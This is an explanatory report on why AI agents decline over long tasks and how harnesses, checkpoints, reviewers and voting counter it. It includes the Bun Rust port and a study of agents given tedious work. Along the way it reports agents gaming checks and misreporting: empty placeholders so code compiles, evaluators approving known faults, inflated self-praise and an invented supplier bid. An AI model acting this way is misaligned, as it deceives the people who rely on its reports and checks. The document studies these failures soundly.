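Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents become more prone to copying patterns as the context grows. This resembles self-conditioning, except that the repeated actions need not be errors. An agent that has made fifty profitable purchases, each correct at the time, is more likely to make a fifty-first even after the reason for buying has gone. A later study, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), builds on the same public code and also attributes agents' weakening goals to pressure from the context. If that is the main cause, the content of a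 run matters more than its length, and a short history full of the wrong examples could do more harm than a long one that keeps restating the goal.

### Consistent and random errors

Some researchers expect loss of coherence to shape how advanced AI systems fail. A system might fail by steadily pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or by acting in ways that serve no goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of a model's error belongs to each kind. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

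error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. If the correct answer is 10 and a model always answers 14, its average squared error is 16, all of it bias, and its incoherence is 0. If it answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half, its average squared error is still 16, but its average answer is correct, so all the error is variance and its incoherence is 1. The researchers apply the same idea to the probabilities a model gives each option in multiple-choice questions, and to which tests its code passes in coding tasks.

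Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning and, in software tasks, with the number of actions it took. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question that were longer and shorter than the median. The longer attempts had much higher incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

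Length may not be the cause, however. When the researchers set a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for most models. A model may instead produce a long answer because it has become confused. A larger budget may also give it more chances to correct itself. Averaging several attempts reduced the random part of the error in proportion to the number of attempts, as statistical theory predicts, while the consistent part stayed the same.

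Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence tended to rise with size, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. They also trained models of different sizes to imitate a simple step-by-step procedure for approaching a target. Larger models came closer to the target, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was random. The researchers infer that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will tend to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

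One objection is that incoherence measures the share of a model's error that is random, rather than the amount. Suppose a model's total error falls from 20, of which 10 is random, to 5, of which 4 is random. Its incoherence rises from 50 to 80 percent, even though its random error has fallen by more than half. A more capable model can therefore score as more incoherent and still be far better at completing a long plan, whatever the plan's goal.

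The measure also compares separate attempts, whereas coherence in a long run concerns the steps within one attempt. An agent that chose a different goal each time, then pursued it flawlessly for a month, would score highly incoherent. The Vending-Bench agents that made the same mistake about deliveries across runs would score less incoherent, even though their businesses failed. The tests were also much shorter than a simulated year, and the models date from 2025.

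The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. Every task with a bias score had a known correct answer, and the researchers believe that none of them meaningfully rewarded the wrong thing. They acknowledge that where training does reward the wrong thing, the resulting consistent error could come to dominate as models improve. A narrow instruction to make money can encourage conduct such as Opus 5's invention of supplier bids. The model's random errors can shrink without making that conduct any less likely.

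## Restarts, written notes and checks

A harness can divide a long task into parts, start each part with an empty context window, and have the agent test and save its work before it goes on. Each of these saves is a checkpoint, so if the agent fails later, it loses only the work done since the last one.

### Notes for an agent that remembers nothing

In November 2025, Anthropic published a harness that lets coding agents build one program over many sessions, each starting with an empty context window. The main difficulty, according to the company's post as quoted by VentureBeat, is that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Prabaker and Wilson (2026), two Anthropic employees, explained the method step by step in their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*.

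Suppose a user asks for a copy of the chat program Slack. An agent called the initializer first turns the request into a list of features. Each entry describes how to test the feature and is initially marked as not passing. The initializer also creates a progress file, a script that starts the program, and a repository that keeps every saved version of the code.

At the start of the next session, the agent reads the progress file, starts the program and runs a quick test to confirm that it still works. The agent then picks one feature that has not passed, writes the code and tries it in a browser. For a messaging feature, it might send a message, check that it appears, reload the page and check that it is still there. If the test succeeds, the agent saves the code and marks the feature as passed. The harness then starts another session, and this continues until every feature has passed.

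A fresh session removes several causes of decline. The model reads a short text that contains none of its earlier wrong answers, and it has no reason to wrap up early for lack of space. It reads the goal from a file, so a poor summary cannot delete it. But mistakes in the code carry over. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, every edit ran in a new session, and the documents still deteriorated because nothing checked them between edits.

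The rested snapshot that Shulman imagined would keep everything the worker had learned, while a new session has only what earlier sessions saved. Cognition found that notes its model wrote for itself left out important details. The feature list is less prone to this problem because the initializer writes it once, at the start, and later sessions are meant to change only the marks. Anthropic's team stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than a text document.

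A fixed list can also preserve a bad plan. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the initializer could list hundreds of features, and later sessions had to carry out its mistaken design decisions. In a later harness, Anthropic used a planning agent that described what the product should do but left most technical details to the agent that built it.

### What a checkpoint saves

If the hazard is constant, an agent that attempts a task three times as long as its 50% horizon in one unbroken run succeeds with probability 0.5³, or 12.5 percent, so it needs eight attempts on average. If failures show only at the end, every attempt takes three horizons of work, and the average total is 24 horizons. An agent with a two-hour horizon would therefore do, on average, work that would take a human 48 hours in order to complete a six-hour task.

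The task can instead be split into twelve equal segments, with a check after each. A segment is a quarter of a horizon long, so the agent completes it with probability 0.5^0.25, or 84 percent. When a check fails, the agent returns to the last checkpoint and repeats only that segment. Each segment takes 1.19 attempts on average, so the whole task takes about 3.6 horizons of work, or just over seven hours for the same agent. Even if every check took as much work as the segment it covered, the total would be only 7.1 horizons.

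This saving comes partly from noticing failures sooner and partly from keeping finished work. An agent that noticed every failure immediately but had to start again from the beginning would need about 10 horizons. Dividing the task does not help by itself, because the chance that all twelve segments succeed the first time is still 12.5 percent (0.84^12).

The calculation works only if the check detects failed segments. If it misses one failure in ten, the agent still finishes quickly, but the chance that all twelve accepted segments are sound is only 80 percent. If it misses half of the failures, the chance is 34 percent. A check that rejects good work does less harm, since the agent only has to repeat the segment.

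The calculation also assumes that every retry has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier failures. METR's results for GPT-5 show that this assumption can be badly wrong: the model failed some tasks on every attempt. If one of the twelve segments requires a skill the agent lacks, the agent may repeat it forever. A harness therefore needs a rule for giving up. One add-on for Claude Code, which sends the agent back to work whenever it tries to stop too soon, lets the user limit the number of repetitions.

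### Whether fresh agents fail more often

One objection to restarts follows from Hamilton's finding that k is below 1 for AI agents. If the hazard is highest at the start of a task, an agent that keeps going will face a lower hazard later, while each fresh agent will begin at the highest hazard again.

The table below compares the two approaches on a task three horizons long. The work figures assume that checks catch every failure and that the unbroken run is checked only at the end.

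| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken run succeeds | 12.5% | 26% |
| One of twelve segments succeeds | 84% | 74% |
| All twelve succeed without retries | 12.5% | 3% |
| Average work, unbroken | 24 horizons | 11.5 horizons |
| Average work, checked segments | 3.6 horizons | 4.1 horizons |

The objection is correct for unchecked segments. With k at 0.6, dividing the task without checks lowers the chance of success from 26 percent to 3 percent. But with checks and retries, the segments together need little more than a third of the work of the unbroken task, because a failure wastes a quarter of a horizon of work instead of three horizons.

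The objection is stronger when checks are unreliable. If every check misses one failure in ten and k is 0.6, the divided task yields a sound result 66 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for an unbroken run that passes the same kind of check at the end. With a constant hazard, the divided task does better, at 80 percent compared with 59. In both cases the divided task still takes less than half the work of the unbroken run, and its owner could put some of the saved work into a more thorough final check.

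These figures for k = 0.6 treat a curve fitted across many tasks as if it described a single run. If k is below 1 only because some tasks are easier than others, and the hazard within each task is constant, then splitting up a task doesn't change its chance of success, and the drop from 26 percent to 3 percent does not occur. If agents do become more reliable during a run, perhaps because they get to know the code, a restart discards some of that advantage, and how much would depend on the notes.

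### A second agent as reviewer

Some failures, such as a program that does not start, are easy to detect automatically. Others can only be found by judging the work, and agents are poor judges of their own work. Anthropic reported that its agents confidently praised work that a person could see was mediocre, especially in design, where there is no clear-cut test. Its 2026 harness therefore used a separate agent, the evaluator, to judge the work with its own context and instructions.

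Before the building agent wrote any code for a feature, it proposed what it would build and how to test it. The evaluator objected to weak tests or excessive plans, and the two exchanged files until they agreed. The evaluator later opened the finished program in a browser, clicked through it as a user would and graded it against the agreement. The agreement for the level editor in a program for making video games had 27 criteria. If the work scored below a threshold on any general standard, the building agent had to try again.

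Anthropic compared this harness with a single agent by giving both the same one-sentence request for a program that lets users make simple video games. The single agent's program looked plausible, but its central feature did not work: characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the keyboard. The full harness produced a playable program, although a wall too high to jump over blocked the player in one level. According to Prabaker and Wilson, that run took about six hours and cost about $200, more than 20 times the cost of the single agent's run.

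This was one comparison on one request, and the engineer who built the harness judged the results. It also can't isolate the reviewer's effect, because the harness had a planner that expanded the one-sentence request into a specification with 16 features, and its agents could use far more computing. Running the single agent twenty times and having a person choose the best result would have been a fairer comparison at the same price.

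The evaluator was unreliable in early runs. It found real faults but then justified approving the work anyway, and its superficial testing missed subtle bugs. The engineer read its records, found where its judgment differed from his, and rewrote its instructions over several rounds. Some faults in less prominent features still got through. In terms of the twelve-segment example, he was reducing the share of failures that the check misses, and he could do this only because he could recognize the failures himself.

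A reviewer also can't detect a fault it can't observe. In another test, the agents built a program for composing music. The evaluator, Claude, set the tempo, entered a melody and added drums without trouble, but it couldn't hear the output. The people who listened to it thought the music was poor.

### A million moves without an error

When steps are very small, a harness can replace the reviewer with a vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this method on the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, whose shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Models that write out the whole solution do well with up to five or six disks, but their success rate falls to zero beyond that.

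The researchers gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small, inexpensive model. The prompt contained a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model had to reply with the next move and the resulting position. The harness collected replies until one answer had three more votes than any other, then passed that answer to the next call. The system completed every move correctly.

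Suppose a single reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case for a vote. If the winner needs a lead of d votes, then

chance of choosing the right answer = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

For most replies, the model's error rate was roughly one in 1,000. Without a vote, the chance of a million correct moves in a row would be practically zero. If the winning answer must lead by two votes, the formula gives a 35 percent chance of solving the whole puzzle, and a required lead of three raises that to 99.9 percent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer puzzle would need just a few more votes per move.

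The formula also assumes that errors are independent. If the model tends to make the same mistake on a particular move, more votes will only confirm it. In a trial on 10,000 random moves, the model tried each move twice and never got the same move wrong both times, which is encouraging. But some moves in the full puzzle were harder than others, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

To reduce shared mistakes, the harness discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, because the model had often got stuck in a loop of confused reasoning. The harness replaced bad replies instead of repairing their format, since a repair would have kept the confused answer and a new reply took little compute.

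The puzzle suits this method well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the system only had to carry it out, and they knew in advance what counted as a step. The next agent needs only a few numbers, while the agent repairing the online shop may need to understand thousands of lines of code. Each move also has one right answer under the strategy, so the harness can count identical replies. In programming, two people can fix the same fault correctly without writing any of the same lines. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using another model to decide when different replies mean the same thing, but the method would then again depend on a judge that can make mistakes.

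A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, as the researchers acknowledge. The result shows that an agent system can complete a million dependent steps using a model that errs about once in a thousand steps. It is unclear how many real tasks can be divided as cleanly. Voting also would not correct a wrong strategy in the prompt, because the agents would still vote for the steps that follow it.

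### Porting Bun in eleven days

A large software project from May 2026 is closer to ordinary work. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors Bun had been having. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that Claude agents ported the original 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments, in 11 days under his supervision, using about 50 automated procedures called workflows.

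Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in one language should translate into the other. Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide for all the agents to follow. Sumner then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 agents were working at once.

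The reviewers saw the changed code but none of the writer's reasoning, and they had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case, they found code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice. After the translation, the agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failures in Bun's test suite. Two days after the first full round of automated tests, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

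The agents produced 690 million tokens in total, enough to fill a million-token context window 690 times. No single agent had to stay coherent for 11 days, because each handled a file, a batch of errors or a failing test. The state of the project was recorded in the code, the guides and the lists of remaining errors.

Sumner had to repair the harness along the way. About two minutes into the full translation, agents began to undo one another's work because they shared one copy of the code, so he changed the workflow to forbid the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, some agents substituted empty placeholders for functions that would not compile. The code then compiled even though the agents had not done the work, a kind of failure that a weak check misses. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions so that they would reject such workarounds. He spent most of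 the 11 days reading output and correcting the workflows, so the project is evidence about supervised agents.

The Bun project also started with a more complete description of a correct result than most projects have. Bun's existing tests make more than a million separate comparisons, and they worked on the new version without translation because they are written in a third language, TypeScript. The agents had to make the new program behave like the old one, so most decisions about what to build were already made.

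Even so, the tests missed some faults. The port passed every test before Sumner merged it, with none skipped or deleted, but it introduced 19 regressions (features that had worked before and no longer did) that he knows of. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. The team has since fixed the regressions. Sumner also counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes.

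He estimates the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices and thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Estimates of how long people will take tend to be too low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take 18 or more because programmers keep adding features to the old version. The 11-day rewrite left little time for such changes.

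Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, so his account is also an advertisement for his employer's product. Outsiders can check some of it. He says Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June. Willison searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the version number of a Bun release that was not yet public, which supports the claim.

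### Company reports of runs lasting days

Other reports of very long runs give much less detail. Wilson said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had worked for roughly 30 hours at a time, but he named no benchmark. He also recalled Boris Cherny of Anthropic saying that Claude Code's runs had grown from about 20 minutes to several days. S4 Capital claims runs of up to two days without mistakes, but no outsider has confirmed this. These reports don't count failed runs, so they show that long runs can happen but not how often they succeed.

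S4's Wesley ter Haar told Digiday that, until a few months earlier, developers had to write instructions for how agents should divide tasks and hand over work. Current models, he said, "spin up their own agentic setup". If he is right, models now design part of the harness.

Anthropic's engineers have been removing parts of their harness for a similar reason. They see each part as an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and newer models make some of these assumptions out of date. With Opus 4.6, they stopped splitting the work into single features and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. The agent then built software for about two hours in one continuous session, relying on compaction instead of restarts. The evaluator became unnecessary for work the model could do reliably by itself, but it still found important faults in harder work.

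Prabaker said that Opus 4.5 still finished early and Opus 4.6 did not, which puts the end of restarts one model later than Anthropic's written posts did. When audience members suggested fixed limits on how full a context window should get, Wilson said developers should test both approaches on their own tasks.

Agents that stay in service for weeks also need protection against ordinary computer failures. In Anthropic's November 2026 guide to always-on agents, Hu recommends that the harness write each incoming message or timer event to a stored list, and that a separate program start runs from that list. If events started the agent directly, two arriving together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event.

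A crash can also come in the middle of a task. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes software that records the result of every step involving the outside world. Suppose an agent orders parts for a factory. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. If its computer restarts in the second week, the software reruns the program but skips the recorded steps, so the agent resumes where it left off without asking the manager again or ordering the parts twice.

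But Prakash warns that a task can survive a crash and still be wrong. The supplier might raise the price while the agent is waiting, and the record would still contain the price the manager approved. The agent has to check with the supplier again to catch the change.

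## Whether the decline of AI agents is a kind of fatigue

An agent that starts fresh with good notes can do better than one that has been running for hours, much as a person works better after a night's sleep. If the decline during a long run is fatigue, AI labor does tire. Otherwise, AI may be tireless and still do worse work as a run goes on. Determining which is true requires a description of human fatigue specific enough to test on an agent.

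### How people tire

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its radar operators were missing German submarines. He had observers spend two hours watching a clock hand move in regular steps and reporting its rare double jumps. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that detection fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and more slowly after that. The clock did not become harder to read, so the change must have been in the observers. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* reports that the decline can begin within five minutes on some tasks.

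An observer may miss a jump because he sees it less clearly or because he has become more reluctant to report one. Hemmerich and colleagues cite recent experiments in which reluctance and brief lapses of attention reliably predicted the decline, while a loss of sensitivity did not. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) note in *Advances in vigilance research* that psychologists still disagree about why the decline happens, after more than 75 years of research.

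The effects of lost sleep build up over days. Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003), in *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness*, studied 48 healthy adults who either spent four, six or eight hours a night in bed for two weeks or went three nights without any sleep. Performance in the four-hour and six-hour groups kept getting worse. According to soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, by the end the six-hour group had as many lapses of attention as people who had missed one whole night, and the four-hour group as many as people who had missed two. The participants were largely unaware of their decline. Their sleepiness ratings rose at first, then rose only slightly while their performance continued to fall.

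Lapses increased almost in proportion to the total time people spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. Someone who spends six hours a day in bed is awake for at least 18 hours, which is 2.2 hours over that threshold. Over two weeks, the excess adds up to about 30 hours.

Long working weeks have a similar effect. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) analyzed the records of British munitions workers during the First World War. Their output rose in proportion to their hours up to about 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and total output peaked at about 63 hours. People who worked 70 hours produced about as much as those who worked 56. Working without a day of rest also reduced the week's output by about 10 percent, even when total hours were the same.

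Pencavel estimates that, with both effects combined, 48 hours over six days produced slightly more output than 70 hours over seven. The average hour in the longer week therefore produced about a third less. Most of the workers earned more if they produced more, so they had a reason to keep up their pace. The true effect of fatigue may be larger, because people who fell ill after long weeks do not appear in the output figures.

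In the more flexible of the curves that Pencavel fitted, hourly output within a shift rose for the first four and a half to six hours before it began to fall, which suggests that people can warm up and tire on the same day.

### A store that runs out or a signal to stop

According to one family of theories, effort uses up something that the body or mind must then replace. The best-known version, "ego depletion", says that self-control consumes a limited resource, which many researchers took to be glucose. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs* that this version is probably wrong. Several reviews that pooled earlier experiments cast doubt on the evidence for it. Vision is also among the brain's largest uses of glucose, so if glucose were the resource, recognizing faces should tire people more than arithmetic with large numbers, but everyday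 experience suggests the opposite. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* calls a broader version, in which the resource is attention itself, the predominant explanation of why people get worse at monitoring tasks.

Agrawal and colleagues propose instead that fatigue is a signal that rest has become more valuable than further work. Rest can be valuable even when nothing has run out. Suppose a delivery driver learns that a bridge is closed but hasn't yet worked out what that means for the 20 routes that cross it. If she stops to think, she delivers nothing for a while but saves time later. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the brain does something similar at rest by replaying past experiences and updating its estimates of which actions lead to reward. In their model, the brain can't replay and act at the same time, so it has to weigh the reward from the next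 action against the benefit of replay. They identify the feeling of fatigue with the value of replay, and boredom with the value of exploring something new.

If fatigue means that a resource has run out, a bonus should not restore it. Theories that explain fatigue as a weighing of benefits against drawbacks predict that a bonus can reduce the decline, because it makes continuing more worthwhile.

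An agent does not fit either account well. Its context window is in a sense a limited resource that work uses up, but waiting does not free any space, and the model's weights do not run down with use. An ordinary agent also replays nothing during a pause, because the harness isn't calling the model. A harness can have the model review its history and write notes, which is a little like the driver stopping to think, but this takes more computing and would not happen if the agent were left idle overnight.

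### Testing the decline against four marks

Despite their disagreements, both kinds of theory describe fatigue as having four features. Performance falls over time even though the task gets no harder, the exertion itself causes the fall, the effect carries over to other tasks, and rest removes it. More than a century ago, the psychologist Edward Thorndike defined fatigue by the last of these, as "that diminution in efficiency which rest can cure" (quoted by Agrawal and colleagues).

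Carry-over can appear even when performance on the original work doesn't decline. In one six-hour experiment, people did either easy or hard exercises in memory and task switching. Both groups performed steadily on the exercises, but only the group doing the hard ones increasingly chose small rewards soon over larger rewards later. In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), Pencavel also looked for carry-over between weeks by comparing workers' output with their hours in adjacent weeks, on the hypothesis that a long week leaves too little time to recover before the next.

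A change of task can provide some of the benefit of rest. Agrawal and colleagues describe experiments in which people partway through a monitoring task rested, switched to another task, or kept monitoring. Those who rested did best at monitoring afterward, those who kept going did worst, and those who switched fell in between. The people who switched did better when the other task was less like monitoring.

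The following table applies the four marks to the kinds of decline that researchers have found in agents.

| Kind of decline | Falls with time at constant difficulty | Caused by exertion | Carries over to other tasks | Removed by rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding errors | No. Accuracy per step can stay the same. | No. More steps give more chances to fail. | No. Unrelated work does not build on the faulty result. | No. The mistake stays until something corrects it. |
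| Self-conditioning | Yes, in models that do not use the thinking mode. | No. Errors that researchers planted also lower accuracy. | Untested within a run. Not in a new run. | No. The errors stay in the text. |
| A filling context | Yes, though less in larger models. | No. Blank spaces lower accuracy too. | Probably within a run. Not in a new run. | No. Waiting does not shorten the text. |
| Lost coherence | Sometimes. Some agents abandoned simple work they had been doing. | Doubtful. Several breakdowns began with a misread delivery date. | Often within a run, since a false belief can affect everything. Not in a new run. | No. An agent needs new information or a restart. |

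"Not in a new run" applies only if the new run doesn't inherit damaged files or misleading notes. If it does, the damage carries over, as a faulty ledger would to a new bookkeeper.

None of the four kinds of decline has all the marks of fatigue. Self-conditioning and a filling context come closest, because both can lower accuracy on steps that are no harder than earlier ones. Someone who saw only a graph of accuracy over time could easily mistake either for fatigue. They differ from fatigue in what happens when the agent stops working.

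No experiment appears to have tested how a break affects an agent, so the answers about rest are inferred from how agents work. During a pause, neither the weights nor the text changes, so the model should calculate the same probabilities afterward as it would have before. A pause can do harm if the harness changes the text, as it did in the Claude Code fault that affected idle sessions. A change of task would not help an agent as it helps a person, because within the same run the other task only adds more text.

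### A fresh run beside a long one

Suppose the agent repairing the online shop has reached step 200 and begun to make careless mistakes. Its owner starts a second run with the same weights and gives both agents the same small change to make. The new agent's text is short and contains none of the earlier mistakes, so the agent should work about as well as the first one did at the beginning. Unlike a person, who can't be rested and exhausted at once, the same model can do good work in one run and poor work in another at the same moment, even on the same server.

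Moving a long run's text to a server that has been idle all week should leave the decline just as bad, because the model still works from the same text. If use tired a model, every customer's run would get worse as other customers used the model, because all the runs depend on copies of the same weights. The decline is therefore a property of the run, and mainly of its text.

Exertion can still matter indirectly. An agent that works for ten hours produces a long text with some mistakes in it, and that text can lower its later accuracy. But the text would have the same effect on the next token if another model or a person had written it, whereas a tired person stays tired even when working from a rested colleague's notes.

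This argument holds only if work doesn't change the model's weights. Alex Imas notes in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* that companies are investing in models that learn continuously from what they do. One of them, Adaption Labs, had just raised $50 million when he wrote. If a model's weights changed as it worked, a bad week could leave it worse at an unrelated task later. Time spent processing past experience might then be valuable, as it is in Agrawal and colleagues' theory. Such a model could need something like rest, and its owner could no longer assume that a new run would start fresh.

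### A long run with its errors removed

An experimenter can also keep a run long but correct its history, which can make accuracy at turn 100 similar to accuracy at turn 1. In the running-total experiment, planted errors lowered accuracy at turn 100 even in models that were nearly perfect with a correct history. The researchers had written all the earlier answers in both conditions, so the models had done none of that work. A history full of mistakes can therefore make a model look worn out when it has only just started.

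Removing old mistakes makes a self-conditioning model less likely to make new ones, though in smaller models this would restore only part of the lost accuracy, because the length of the text also lowered it. A tired bookkeeper, by contrast, would be just as likely to make a new mistake after a colleague secretly corrected the ledger. The next balance might still come out right, because the bookkeeper would be adding to a correct figure.

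An experiment in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* suggests that removing text indiscriminately can do more harm than good. On three tracking tasks of up to 32 operations, the model had its full history in one condition and only recent turns and a record of the current state in another. The success rate fell with the number of steps in both conditions, but it fell faster with the shortened history.

With the full history, the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) fell by about 36 percent each time the number of steps doubled. With the shortened history, they fell by half. After one doubling, an agent that had succeeded 80 percent of the time would drop to about 72 percent with the full history and 67 percent with the shortened one.

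Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the text. That goes too far, because shortening the history also removed information that the model may have needed. The shorter text could have helped, but less than the missing information hurt. Still, the result counts against equating a cleared history with sleep, since sleep does not normally make a person forget the job. When all the operations arrived in a single message, success started lower but fell at nearly the same rate as with the full history, so the decline did not depend on the model having worked through many turns.

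### The nurse on the next shift

A hospital replaces its nurses before they become too tired, but information about patients can be lost when the shift changes. Suppose a patient mentions at three in the morning that a certain painkiller makes him dizzy, and the night nurse forgets to write it down. When he asks for something for the pain at ten o'clock, the day nurse, who is rested and careful, gives him that drug, although the exhausted night nurse would have chosen another one.

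An agent after compaction is much like the day nurse. When the model reached for the online shop's live database, its summary lacked one sentence from the developer, but the model itself was in no worse condition than before. Rest would help neither the nurse nor the agent, and a more capable nurse would still not know about the dizziness unless she thought to ask. In both cases the better remedy is a fuller record, or a rule about what the record must contain.

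Handover loss is therefore a closer analogy than fatigue for what goes wrong after compaction or a restart, and it explains why both can hurt performance even though they shorten the text. The analogy does not cover self-conditioning or the loss of accuracy in long texts, where the agent has the complete record but the record is too long or full of mistakes. A handover would help in those cases, provided the outgoing worker passed on the facts and left out the mistakes. Lost coherence often falls between these two kinds of problem. The agent that decided its vending business was dead resembled a worker who trusts a false log entry, and a successor who inherited the same log might well have trusted it too.

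Handovers between agents also differ from those between people because two runs of the same model have identical training. The second run is likely to understand the first one's notes as they were meant, but the two may also share blind spots. If the model tends to treat a certain kind of detail as unimportant, the first run may not record it and the second may not look for it.

Hospitals have to accept some loss of information at handovers because nurses need sleep, but an agent's owner can choose whether to restart it. A restart makes sense if the accumulated text is doing more harm than good, and otherwise the agent can continue through the night. The owner can also keep the complete record for the agent to search, whereas a day nurse has a complete record only if the night nurse wrote everything down.

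### Whether to call it fatigue anyway

Some researchers use the word for language models without implying that the models need rest. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, define cognitive fatigue as a progressive decline within a run, during which a model follows its instructions less closely, its internal state becomes less stable and its confidence becomes less reliable. They measure it at every token with a Fatigue Index:

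FI = 0.40A + 0.35E + 0.25D

A rises as the model attends less to its original prompt. E rises when the model's next-token predictions become unusually certain or uncertain. D rises as the model's internal state moves away from its state at the end of the prompt. Each ranges from 0 to 1, and the researchers chose the three weights in advance based on how much they thought each signal mattered.

In tests on nine models with 1 to 13 billion weights, the index gave a randomly chosen degraded output a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one about 95 percent of the time. It also rose with repetition, a common sign that a model's writing has broken down. The measurement may have practical uses, since *Chatsparent* (2026), a demonstration program, tracks the same three signals while a model writes and intervenes when they get worse.

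But the index can be high before a model has done much work. In one test, Marwah and colleagues had a model write 60 tokens with contexts of different lengths. With the longest context, attention to the prompt was close to zero throughout, so that part of the index was high from the start. This differs from human fatigue, since a person who is handed a thick folder on arriving at work isn't tired yet. The models were also small and wrote single texts, so the results are weak evidence about large models that act as agents for hours.

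A better argument for calling the decline fatigue comes from economics. Pencavel describes effective labor as hours worked multiplied by effort per hour, where effort changes with the number of hours. His formula combines fatigue, stress, monotony and stimulation, because an employer who wants to know what a 70-hour week will produce doesn't have to separate them. Similarly, someone deciding whether to give a ten-hour job to an agent or a person needs to know how good the work will be in the tenth hour. If the agent's accuracy has dropped by then, the reason makes no difference to the result. On this view, a comparison with human labor requires only a functional equivalent of fatigue.

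The reason does matter once the owner can do something about the decline. The effective remedies are to correct the agent's history, shorten it or start again, whereas the shorter hours that would help a tired person would achieve nothing. The effective remedies take seconds or minutes. If an agent restarts every two hours and needs three minutes each time to read its notes and test the program, it loses less than 3 percent of its time. Unlike a munitions worker exhausted on Wednesday afternoon, the agent can start again as if it were Monday morning, but it loses whatever its notes leave out.

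For work that divides into short, well-documented jobs, an agent's weekly output should therefore stay proportional to its hours up to the full 168 in a week, with no equivalent of Pencavel's threshold at 49 hours. The word "fatigue" is misleading for such work because it suggests a limit on total labor that does not exist. When a single job depends on everything the agent has learned along the way, every restart sets the work back, and the functional comparison to fatigue is fair. A long run on such a job has to be judged by how well the work holds up, including any losses from compaction, and the agent's ability to start another run overnight helps little.

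### Agents given tedious work

People also work less well when they resent a job, and agents might do the same after long or thankless tasks. In early 2026, Imas, Andy Hall and Jeremy Nguyen tested whether tedious work changes what agents say, using 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They told each agent it was "Worker C" on a team of four and had it summarize a technical document according to strict rules.

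Half the agents received clear feedback and had their work accepted quickly. For the other half, a manager rejected adequate summaries five or six times and said only that they did not fully meet the rules. The researchers also varied the manager's tone, the pay, and whether weak workers faced shutdown and replacement. Afterward, each agent answered a political survey on a scale from 1 to 7.

Agents that had gone through the repeated rejections expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system. The shift was 2 to 5 percent of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points. Measured in standard deviations, it was largest for Sonnet 4.5, at about 0.6. Sonnet also became more supportive of labor unions and redistribution, while the other two models did not. Neither pay nor the manager's manners made a large difference.

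In a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions, agents wrote notes for future instances of themselves. New agents that read notes from the tedious condition also expressed more critical views, even though their own work was easy. This apparent carry-over depended on the notes, since the new agents had no other way to pick it up. In one note, Gemini 3 Pro warned about arbitrary rules and the feeling of having no voice, yet advised the reader to "simply execute the task as given".

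The experiment shows that the agents' statements changed. The researchers do not report whether the agents' work got worse, and they leave the question of whether such agents shirk or sabotage tasks to later studies. Imas suggests that the agents were playing a role, because their training text contains many human accounts of bad jobs. He does not claim that they had real grievances. Some agents showed signs of knowing that they were in an experiment, which may have influenced their answers.

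Five or six revisions are also a short test of endurance. The agents in the tedious condition did more rounds of work, but they also received unexplained criticism and had longer histories, so the effect can't be attributed to the amount of work. To separate these causes, the researchers could give another group the same number of rounds with clear feedback and fair decisions.

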